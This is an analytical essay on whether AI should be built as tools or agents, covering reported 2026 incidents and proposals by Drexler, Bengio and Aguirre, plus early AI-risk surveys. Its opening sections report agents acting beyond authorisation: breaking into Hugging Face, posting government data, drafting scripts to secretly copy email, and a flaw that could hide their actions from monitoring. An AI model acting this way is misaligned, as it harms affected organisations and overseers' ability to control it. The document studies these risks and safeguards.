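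In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents under a new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Later that month, the company said it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the incidents did not appear to have revealed any non-public information.

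OpenAI paused training twice. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped some kinds of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The second pause came in late September. Condon reported that it came hours after the disclosure about government websites, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links it to a research model that had gained limited access to the internet.

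OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and barring internet access. By 23 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, had meanwhile reviewed the company's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

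The pauses show that a company can take back the freedom it has given to agents, at least for a few weeks and at considerable cost, but not that it will go back to making tools. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as AI develops. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay there. Tallinn had expected competing owners to reason this way, and governments evidently do too.

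On 16 November California sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and of developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was taking the problem seriously, and complained that the state had singled it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). According to the state, OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the company reported these cases itself, that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has ruled on the claims.

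Two days after the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. The company suspected that a training method meant to protect models from malicious instructions had caused the behaviour, but it wasn't sure.

Consumer products have had problems too. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters review of internal messages at Meta that found more than 24 posts describing unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. Muse reminded one employee to answer a private message on the encrypted app Signal, though the employee did not recall giving it access to other apps. Meta called the cases isolated. Signal began blocking screenshots of its app, but its president said agents might still access messages in other ways.

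### Are agents more dangerous, then?

Tallinn and Gwern were right that people would not leave powerful AI systems as tools. Karnofsky had expected reasonable people to wait until they were very confident of safety, and had blamed any exceptions on greed. The agents of 2026 came from large companies that employ safety researchers and publish reports on their failures. These companies gave agents the ability to act because customers wanted it or a test required it, and found some weaknesses in their precautions only afterwards.

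Karnofsky's preferred remedy, security, has held up better than his forecast. OpenAI responded to the incidents mainly with security measures such as isolation and monitoring. But Karnofsky had recommended security to stop reckless people from launching agents, and here the owners launched the agents deliberately and then failed to contain them. Security must then restrain the system itself, which is much closer to the problem that worried the institute.

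The incidents also support Karnofsky's claim that a tool is safer than an agent. A model that could only print text might have suggested breaking into Hugging Face, but a person would have had to do it, and the testers had no reason to. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security firm, makes a similar comparison in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*. He thinks an agent is unlikely to commit a crime in the background while its user is chatting with it, but that the risk is much higher if the user gives it a long, difficult task and walks away.

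This evidence has several weaknesses. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. The number of known incidents depends on how hard companies look and how much they disclose. Nobody has compared an agent with an equally capable tool on the same tasks. Harm from tools is also harder to count, because an intrusion leaves traces that investigators can find, while a person who follows misleading advice may never learn it was misleading. Yudkowsky's objections to tools were mostly about harm from misleading advice, so a record of agents breaking into computers neither confirms nor refutes them.

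The incidents also did far less damage than the catastrophes Karnofsky and Tallinn were discussing. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving similarly could take over the internet. People have already blamed agents for things they probably did not do. When technical failures hit Microsoft, the US aviation authority and other organisations in November, the Secretary of Homeland Security repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. The organisations traced the problems to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug, and IBTimes UK found no evidence that AI was involved.

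So the record supports Karnofsky's view that tools are safer, but also his opponents' view that people would choose agents. That choice reduces the practical value of a tool's safety. If an owner can turn a tool into an agent by adding a short program, and can earn more by doing so, the tool stays safe only as long as the owner holds back, unless the designers or the law can impose limits that are hard to remove.

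## Can a system be designed to stay a tool?

Eric Drexler, Yoshua Bengio and Anthony Aguirre have each proposed a way to get most of the benefits of very capable AI without building a general agent. Drexler would spread the abilities over many limited programs, Bengio would train a system that has no goals, and Aguirre would stop developers from building the most dangerous combination of abilities. All three have to address Tallinn's point that a user can supply the missing step with a short program, and to offer something useful enough that people will accept it in place of an agent.

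### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) described superintelligent AI as many separate systems that each perform some task for people, which he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He rejected the usual picture of a single mind pursuing a goal. In one of his examples, a program could use broad knowledge of the world to translate better than any human, but do nothing except translate.

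The collection is comprehensive because it includes services that develop new services. If nobody has built a program that reads X-rays of horses, a user can ask one of those services to build it. The collection can therefore acquire any ability, although no single program needs to have them all.

This changes how an intelligence explosion might happen. I. J. Good imagined a machine designing a better machine. Drexler started from the fact that AI research consists of many tasks, which people can automate separately. In an invented example, a project might go like this:

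1. One service proposes several designs for a translation program.
2. Another writes the code and trains each version.
3. A third tests the versions on texts that they have not seen.
4. The developers release the best version and use what they learned to improve the research services.

The next project then goes faster, so each advance can speed up the next. But no program has rewritten itself, and the developers, not the translation program, choose what to build next. Drexler concluded that self-improvement has no special connection to agents.

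He also thought people could guide and monitor this research from outside its central loop without slowing it down. This partly answers Gwern's argument about slow human checks. Drexler recognised that programs used in the outside world raise different concerns from basic research. But the attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so research can also cause harm in the outside world if developers fail to contain it.

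Drexler's distinction for services that give advice is much the same as the earlier one between scoring routes and scoring displays. A service that scores only the plans can list several options with their expected costs, benefits and risks. Drexler conceded that competition might still favour systems with perversely appealing messages, and the popularity of sycophantic chatbots suggests he was right to worry.

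One objection is that the services might together form an agent. Drexler replied that a system made of goal-seeking parts need not have a goal of its own. For example, every baker in a city may try to make as much money as possible without the bakeries as a whole trying to maximise anything. He also thought collusion between highly intelligent systems would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

This reply is strongest when people control how the services are connected. Suppose a retailer has separate services that forecast demand, set prices, order stock and buy advertising, and lets each start the next. Nobody set out to build an agent, but the chain acts to increase the retailer's profit without anyone approving its actions. Drexler acknowledged that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour needed more study.

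Integrated agents might also work better. Drexler argued that they offer no compelling value, because customers want particular tasks done, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Today's coding agents are mixed evidence. A single general model plans a change, writes the code and runs the tests, which looks more integrated than a set of specialised services. But CAIS allows for agents as one kind of product, and an agent that works briefly on a task its user chose is still close to a service. Even so, a limited task doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face also had one.

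CAIS does not prevent a user from assembling an agent. Drexler listed this as a risk of CAIS, along with the help CAIS could give malicious people. He expected superintelligent services to exist before dangerous agents appeared, making the agents less valuable to their owners and giving everyone else better ways to deal with them. That would help little in Karnofsky's scenario, where one reckless owner has an overwhelming lead.

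Drexler claimed that CAIS sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. This is plausible for translation or engineering design, but less so for work such as running a busy warehouse, where services that each have only part of the information would constantly have to exchange it.

### An AI that explains and predicts

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal who helped to develop deep learning, wants to remove an AI system's goals instead of dividing up its abilities. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is developing a design called Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million in funding and more than a dozen researchers, and that Tallinn was among its backers.

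*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which Bengio wrote with twelve colleagues, describes a system with two parts. The world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the available data. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and uses the theories to estimate the probability that Y is true given X.

The system weights each theory in proportion to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The prior halves with every extra bit of the theory's length, as in AIXI. To answer a question, the inference machine averages the predictions of all the theories using these weights.

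Suppose one theory about a new drug is that it is safe for everyone, and a second is that it harms people with a certain gene. The second theory takes three more bits to write down, so its prior probability is one eighth as large. But the results of a trial are four times as probable if the second theory is true. The weights are then in the ratio 8 to 4, or two thirds and one third. If a patient has a 1% risk under the first theory and a 40% risk under the second, the system reports the weighted average, 14%, while a program that used only the leading theory would report 1%.

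In practice nobody can list every theory, so Bengio's team plans to train neural networks to approximate the calculation. The team expects this to take less real-world data than current methods, because the rules of a subject are often much simpler than the skill of applying them. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on games generated from the rules. So far, researchers have used these methods only for fairly short theories in particular fields.

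The design also separates facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page stating that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record that the society made this statement in 2025, but the system should assign a very low probability to the statement being true because it fits badly with everything else in the data. This is supposed to let the system learn from what people write without learning to imitate them. Chatbots first learn to continue human text, and may pick up human drives along with the facts.

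### Why no goals should arise

Bengio's team argues that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, goals, and affordances, meaning the actions available to it. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

In this argument, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, but there is no such preference in a program trained only to give accurate probabilities that photographs show cats or dogs. That program acquires a kind of preference if its developers artificially give cats twice as much weight as dogs.

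*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* offers several reasons to expect that no goals will develop:

- Training uses a fixed set of data, so the system can't improve its results by changing the world.
- Every consistent question has exactly one correct probability, which leaves no freedom to choose an answer for its effects.
- The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.
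- A theory with a hidden agenda takes more bits to write down. Ten extra bits reduce its prior probability by a factor of 1,024.

These reasons hold only under certain conditions. A question that contradicts itself has no correct probability, because the calculation divides zero by zero. Bengio's team would have the system reject such questions. The penalty for extra bits protects only against agendas that don't help to explain the data, since a theory that makes the data 1,024 times as probable cancels a ten-bit penalty. The team thinks an agenda would usually make predictions worse, but says the problem needs more research.

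The network also differs from the ideal calculation it approximates. The team expects the network to get closer to the correct probabilities as it receives more computing power, so a larger system should be safer. The team sees the opposite pattern in current AI, where more training appears to make deception more likely. But developers will always have to stop at some point, and the resulting network will contain errors.

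### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues addressed those errors in a formal safety argument. It mainly requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers must never reward or select a system because of what happens when people use its answers. Training may use later events only as things to predict. If two futures are equally likely on the evidence, swapping them must not change the training.

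Their example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the system announces that the number will rise with any probability from 25% to 75%, that becomes the actual probability, so the system could steer the number through its forecasts. To steer it toward 3 from any starting point, the system would have to favour a rise at both 2 and −2. But a consequence-invariant system treats positive and negative numbers as mirror images, so if it favours a rise at −2, it must favour a fall at 2. The requirement rules out many kinds of steering but not all, because the system could still steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image.

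A partly trained network will usually break the symmetry by making uneven mistakes. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how often the mistakes would be dangerous. They call a predictor dangerous if its use, even with a safety filter, would increase the odds of some specified harm by more than a set limit. They also sort all possible predictors into bands with similar amounts of training error. They then prove that

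probability of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the strength of the argument depends on whether R and C are small. Bengio and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training favors dangerous predictors, and R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes.

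To illustrate this, they imagine a filter that lets a mental-health chatbot gradually harm 100 users. If harming each user requires the filter to misjudge 100 messages, it must make 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They present the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the figure is a misleading guide to R, because a single network makes all 10,000 judgements. If the network generally fails to recognise slow manipulation, that one weakness could cause every mistake, and the share of dangerous predictors could be close to one in 100. The example is therefore better support for the team's view of deliberate, complicated plots than for confidence about simple blind spots.

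Another possible objection is that training could accidentally produce a network with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would either reveal its goal in its explanations or have to make the kind of coordinated mistakes that the theorem covers. They concede that a network might have beliefs it can't put into words, and that their design only partly solves this problem.

Developers could test the argument by training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar error. Finding many would show that R is not small, but finding none would not prove that R is small. The case for Scientist AI is still mainly theoretical. For instance, Bengio and colleagues set requirements for separating facts from claims but do not provide a finished algorithm. On 27 July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero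 called essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale.

### A guardrail for agents

Bengio doesn't expect everyone to stop building agents, so his team also proposes Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks an agent's actions in advance. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, it would work in three steps:

1. The world model lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
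2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposed action would break the rule under at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, the system blocks the action.

An agent told not to damage any customer data might decide that old backups don't count. The guardrail would stop it from deleting them if "customer data" could plausibly include backups. The rule therefore doesn't have to be worded perfectly, but the guardrail will also block some harmless actions.

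The 2026 design measures how much the log-odds of harm change if the system releases an answer rather than withholding it. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of harm to the probability of no harm. For example, if releasing an answer raises the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.7, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

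Many small risks can still get through. Ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.4 would all pass, and if their effects added up, the chance of harm would rise from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues note that a real system would need a way to limit the total, such as a risk budget for the whole period of use, but leave the details to later work. The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is reasonable for a chatbot but not for a system that controls a hospital ventilator.

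Bengio told The Guardian, in remarks quoted by TRT World, that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which makes it expensive. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems. In the meantime, Bengio's team proposes to adapt existing language models as guardrails, although these were trained on human text and so have some of the weaknesses that Scientist AI is supposed to avoid.

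### Can a user turn Scientist AI into an agent?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could do this with a program much like Tallinn's master program. The program can make up for the system's lack of memory by including the whole history of actions and observations in each question.

To address this, the team proposes having another copy of Scientist AI check each question and answer for danger, and would also rely on security and law. This could work well if a company runs the system on its own computers and users can reach it only through this guardrail. But somebody who steals or downloads the system can run it without the guardrail.

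The later design also allows for agents. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching or using tools. An agent's goal would then be written in the code instead of hidden in the network, which should make it easier to see. But Bengio and colleagues state that their safety argument covers neither agents built in this way nor deliberate misuse. Karnofsky's warning that his Google Maps AGI could help a malicious person achieve their goals, despite having none of its own, therefore applies here too.

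How much usefulness a system loses by staying a tool depends on the job. Bengio's team argues that science can do without agents even when it requires experiments, because Scientist AI could recommend the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. In the earlier example of a melting point between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a test at 500 degrees gives one bit of information on average, while a test at 10 degrees gives only about 0.08 bits. The system would recommend 500, and people would carry out the test. This keeps most of the advantage Gwern attributed to agents that choose their own data, but it is slower.

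A system designed to stay a tool would not replace a coding agent or a self-driving car, which are valuable mostly because they act. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports Bengio's view that most leading AI companies are still betting on agents in the hope of quick profits and lower costs. He argues that the gain isn't worth the danger. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he says he would not accept a cure for cancer from one AI if another version might go rogue and kill billions of people with biological weapons.

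### Restricting autonomy by law

Aguirre, a physicist, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which also supports LawZero. He wants rules that apply to every developer. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023; last revised March 2025), he calls for closing "the gates" to AGI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead.

According to the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, this would forbid building systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy until their security can be guaranteed. A chess engine is superhuman, but only at chess. A self-driving car has a lot of autonomy but can't do much except drive. A chatbot that only writes text can be general and fairly intelligent, but it leaves all the actions to its user. None of these has all three properties, so each could count as what the essay calls "Tool AI".

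This category is broader than Karnofsky's. The car is an agent by his definition, but Aguirre could allow it because its abilities are narrow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly accepts that people might operate narrow agents safely, but warns that several could collude.

Autonomy is the hardest of the three properties to check because it often depends on the program around a model rather than the model itself. An inspector could examine a commercial product to see which commands it can run and when it waits for approval. But if people can download the model, the inspector has no practical way to find everyone who runs it in a loop on a private computer.

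The proposal therefore also relies on computing power, which is easier to measure. Keep The Future Human calls for standardised tracking and verification of computing power, and also discusses caps on it. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips, each running constantly at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations in about 116 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and how long they had run could tell roughly whether a developer had broken the limit, without understanding the model.

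A cap on computing power limits how capable a system can become, but someone could still turn a permitted model into an agent by putting it into Tallinn's loop. That agent should be less dangerous than one built without a limit, at least until better methods let developers get more out of the same computing power. In a collection of services like Drexler's, each program might stay under the cap while the collection becomes very general, so regulators would have to decide whether to count the programs separately or together.

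A law has an advantage over a design that users can alter, because it can forbid the acting step and punish people who add it. It can also bind competitors who would otherwise be afraid to fall behind. But it would have to be enforced in every country where developers could build such a system, and a government that hopes to win the race has little reason to agree.

Aguirre's essay Keep The Future Human claims that Tool AI can provide almost everything humanity wants and would remain an enormous industry. Companies would work on making smaller systems better, more varied and more specialised, instead of making them ever larger. It is unclear how much "almost" leaves out. The demand for coding agents suggests that many customers would notice the loss of systems that are both general and autonomous, although a moderate cap might restrict only much stronger successors to today's products.

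Aguirre claims in the title of a later essay, listed on Keep The Future Human, that the superintelligent agents people are racing to create "would absorb power, not grant it". If governments and companies believed this, they would have less reason to race, because the winner would lose control along with everyone else. Karnofsky's 2011 argument about the greedy owner rested on a similar assumption.

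Bengio does not rely on technical design alone either. He urged a slowdown in an interview for CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, which reports that he wants companies, governments and AI lab employees to stop developing ever more capable systems.

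## How were estimates of AI risk produced in the early 2010s?

Bengio and Aguirre ask companies to give up a great deal, and whether that is worth it depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Karnofsky and Tallinn faced the same question in 2011, when they argued about whether to fund the Singularity Institute. Nobody had built an AGI, so there were no accidents to count. People who wanted a figure had to either judge the risk directly or calculate it from inputs that were themselves judgements.

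Estimates of AI risk from the early 2010s are easy to misread because they refer to different probabilities. Some give the chance that AGI will exist by a certain year, and others give the chance of catastrophe if it exists. Few give the overall chance of catastrophe.

### Personal judgement

In the May 2011 phone call, Tallinn put the probability of humanity dying from an AGI disaster "in double digits" (Karnofsky and Tallinn), which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. He used the same phrase for the chance of a hard takeoff this century. In June he gave at least a 10% chance that somebody would create an AGI within two decades. Karnofsky thought this last figure sounded reasonable and didn't consider it a key point of disagreement.

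Tallinn did not explain how he arrived at these numbers or how they were related. Suppose he thought a hard takeoff had a 20% chance and was the only way an AGI could kill everyone. At least half of hard takeoffs would then have to be fatal for the overall risk to reach 10%. Someone who thought the risk was only 1% couldn't tell whether they disagreed with him about how likely a hard takeoff was or about how likely it was to be fatal.

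Tallinn suggested that if Karnofsky's estimate of a hard takeoff differed from his, they should spend a day or so going over all the evidence and reasoning to see whether their estimates came closer. Their emails discussed much of it, but they never attached figures to the individual arguments. When they stopped writing in late June, Tallinn still described doing so as the natural next step.

In 2011, Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong user who was often critical of the institute, began emailing AI researchers for their judgement, introducing himself as someone doing informal interviews for a community blog. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his questions. He asked when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and how likely it was to improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within hours, days or five years. He also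 asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Respondents included Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, Kruel interviewed 37 people, and 20 of them answered the question about dates in full. Their median answers were a 10% chance of such an AI by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. (Half of the answers are earlier than the median and half are later.)

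Most respondents seem to have considered extinction implausible. Brandon Rohrer gave it less than 1%, Tim Finin gave 0.1%, and Pat Hayes answered zero and called the idea ludicrous. Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about a probability. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only if their "robot masters" chose to keep some of them.

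These answers look much lower than Tallinn's, and the real gap is probably even larger, because Kruel asked for the chance of extinction if somebody builds a self-modifying AI that is not provably safe. Tallinn gave the overall chance. A respondent who answered 1% and thought there was a 50% chance that anyone would build such an AI would put the overall risk from it at 0.5%.

Respondents may also have understood the condition differently. Someone who believes that nobody can prove an AI safe would take the question to cover every self-modifying AI, while someone else might think only of careless projects. One version of the question set a time limit of 100 years, but the version that AI Impacts gives has none. The interviews are good evidence that many AI researchers did not share the institute's fears, but weaker evidence about the risk, because most of these researchers had never studied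 it.

### A calculation on a slide

Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute thought people should write down their estimates, even poor ones. Her talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, was called "How much it matters to know what matters: A back-of-the-envelope calculation". A mocking report on the conference in The New Atlantis (2009) gives two of her inputs: a 7% risk from AI, which the reporter took to mean the end of the world, and about 7 billion lives affected. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of 490 million lives.

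Salamon also estimated that funding would save roughly 800 lives per $100, or eight per dollar. In the same year, GiveWell estimated that the charity VillageReach would save lives for under $1,000 each. Salamon's estimate implies about 8,000 times as many lives saved per dollar.

Converting expected deaths into lives saved per dollar requires an estimate of how much each dollar reduces the risk. With 7 billion lives at stake, saving eight lives per dollar means that each dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe by about one in 875 million. At that rate, $1 million would lower the probability by about 0.11 percentage points, and $61 million would eliminate the entire 7% risk. This effect sounds far less plausible than the 7% or the 7 billion, so it is the most doubtful part of the calculation.

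Salamon told the audience not to trust the calculation too much and to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she also said the bargain seemed robust, and that assuming a slower takeoff might reduce the result by only a factor of ten. Muehlhauser later wrote that he didn't think the estimate was anywhere near that robust. Salamon agreed, saying the issue seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009 and that her estimate of what a donation could do was now lower, though still high.

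In September 2013 Kruel published Salamon's estimate as eight lives saved per dollar donated to the institute. Other LessWrong users objected that she had estimated the value of funding work on the problem in general, not of giving to one organisation, and that Kruel had left out her warnings. Her talk had made the two easy to confuse, because according to The New Atlantis she ended it by recommending donations to the institute.

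One reader tried the exercise she had suggested. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity* gives a 20% chance to a world in which intelligence is a simple quantity that can increase quickly, 60% to one in which it depends on its surroundings and develops slowly, and 20% to everything else. These numbers are no better supported than Salamon's, but they show that people can disagree about what kind of thing intelligence is before they disagree about any risk.

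### The Uncertain Future

Salamon also worked on a more elaborate method, a website called The Uncertain Future where visitors could enter their beliefs about technology and society and see what these implied about the arrival of AI. According to a project description on Ecosyste.ms, she and several colleagues at the institute developed it mainly in the summer of 2008. The institute announced its release in December 2009.

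*Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009), a paper for a philosophy and computing conference, identified problems with two ways of forecasting AI. Well-known futurists usually described one future in detail, while others confidently described different ones. Psychological research suggests that even experts put too much confidence in specific scenarios that are easy to picture. Extending past trends can also mislead, because the conditions behind a trend can change.

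The program worked roughly as follows:

1. It divided the question into parts, such as how long computers would keep improving at their usual rate, how much computation it takes to model a brain, and how likely a nuclear war or other major disruption was.
2. For each part, the user drew a curve showing how probable the different answers were. Estimates by relevant experts appeared next to the question, and users could adopt them on subjects they knew little about.
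3. The program combined the curves using a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that influence it. In this version, events could happen at any time, not just at yearly steps.
4. The user saw the resulting probabilities for when AI might arrive.

As a simplified example of how the assumptions combine, suppose a user thinks that modelling a brain takes 10¹⁶, 10¹⁸ or 10²⁰ operations per second, each equally likely. Computers currently manage 10¹⁴ and become ten times faster every five years, so they will reach the three levels after 10, 20 and 30 years. But the user also sees a 25% chance that progress will stop after 15 years, in which case computers will reach only the lowest level.

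The chance of having enough computing power is then 33% within 10 years, 58% within 20 years and 83% within 30 years, with a 17% chance that it never arrives. If the user had been asked for a single forecast, he would probably have taken the middle value, assumed steady progress and answered "in 20 years". That scenario has a probability of only 25%. Rayhawk and colleagues reported that many users similarly discovered that the future they had considered the main one accounted for less than half of the probability.

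The Uncertain Future's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, promised room for a visitor's "full uncertainty", but the program restricted the shape of the probability curves. Most questions used a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor. This suits somebody who doesn't know whether a brain needs a thousand or a million times more computation than a current machine, but not somebody who sees two separate possibilities with nothing between them. The site's FAQ also raised the more basic problem of what can go wrong when people just make up their probabilities.

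The program ensured that the result followed from the inputs, but the inputs were still guesses, and the developers had chosen which variables to include and how they affected one another. They called the program an early trial with many simplifications. It was probably most useful for letting two people with different results compare their inputs and find where they disagreed.

The program would not have settled much between Karnofsky and Tallinn, however. They disagreed about what kind of AGI people would build and what those people would do with it, while the program dealt with when AI would arrive, which they did not seriously dispute. To estimate risk from an arrival date, the institute would also have needed variables for the AGI's design, its owners and the precautions they took.

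### Expert surveys

Other researchers put the same questions to a larger group and reported the spread of answers. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled the participants of a January 2011 conference held by their own institute, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. They received 35 completed forms, a response rate of about 41%.

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger survey that they carried out in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups and received 170 responses, or 31%:

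- PT-AI, the participants of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims that AI would progress easily. 49% responded.
- AGI, the participants of two 2012 conferences on artificial general intelligence. Most did technical work and were committed to building AGI. 65% responded.
- EETN, the members of the Greek association for AI researchers. 10% responded.
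- TOP100, the hundred most cited living authors in AI. 29% responded.

The median answers to the question about dates, with Kruel's for comparison, were:

| Group | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | 20 | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 35 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| PT-AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
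| EETN | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All four groups of Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The rows are not fully comparable, because each survey defined the AI differently. Sandberg and Bostrom asked about a machine that could replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need common sense or social skills. Müller and Bostrom asked about a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. Kruel asked only about science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Sandberg and Bostrom's stricter definition may be one reason their dates are later.

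Respondents also disagreed much more than the medians suggest. In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, answers for the 50% date ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that such a machine was impossible. Müller and Bostrom left answers of "never" out of their averages. For the 90% date, 28 people answered "never", so the median of 2075 is earlier than it would be with those answers included.

Sandberg and Bostrom also asked how likely IBM's Watson was to beat the human champions at *Jeopardy!* a month later. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. But a single event can't show whether 64.5% was a good estimate, and forecasting a quiz show a month ahead is very different from forecasting a new technology decades ahead.

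### How bad did the experts expect it to be?

Müller and Bostrom also asked people to assume that such an AI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad". Müller and Bostrom summarised the combined 31% as a chance of about one in three that the development would be bad or extremely bad.

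The 18% figure depends heavily on who answered. The AGI group put the probability of catastrophe at 24% and PT-AI put it at 18%, but TOP100 put it at only 8% and EETN at 6%. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If the four groups counted equally, the average would be 14%.

These percentages are means, whereas the dates in the table are medians. A few extreme answers can raise a mean considerably. If nine people answer 5% and one answers 90%, the mean is 13.5%. So a mean of 18% does not show that a typical respondent considered the risk that high.

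In the Oxford survey, many individual respondents gave a lot of weight to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the split in the results was not between optimists and pessimists. Respondents' field of work made no significant difference to their answers.

Both surveys had a selection problem. People who attend a conference on machine intelligence usually already think the subject is worth their time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he considered it biased and a waste of time. To find out whether such people would have changed the results, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not responded. Only three then took part, which is too few to tell.

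Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) considered TOP100 the only early sample that avoided the main problems, partly because Müller and Bostrom had selected it by an objective criterion. That makes its 8% the most informative figure of its kind from this period. But it comes from only 29 people, and being cited often for work on AI doesn't make someone good at predicting how AI will affect society.

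Estimates can depend on who is surveyed, as an earlier poll suggests. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of respondents thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Most respondents in the later surveys expected something similar much sooner, though the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

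### The record of earlier predictions

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined earlier AI predictions and found a poor record. Müller and Bostrom cite a later paper the two wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and add that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when people are asked.

Some of the new surveys fit this pattern well. Kruel's respondents put the 50% date about 24 years ahead, and Müller and Bostrom's put it about 27 years ahead. A date about 25 years away is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check it. These respondents may still be right, since a forecast repeated for decades can eventually come true. But if experts in every decade say AI is the same number of years away, that number probably reflects how people make forecasts more than it reflects anything about AI.

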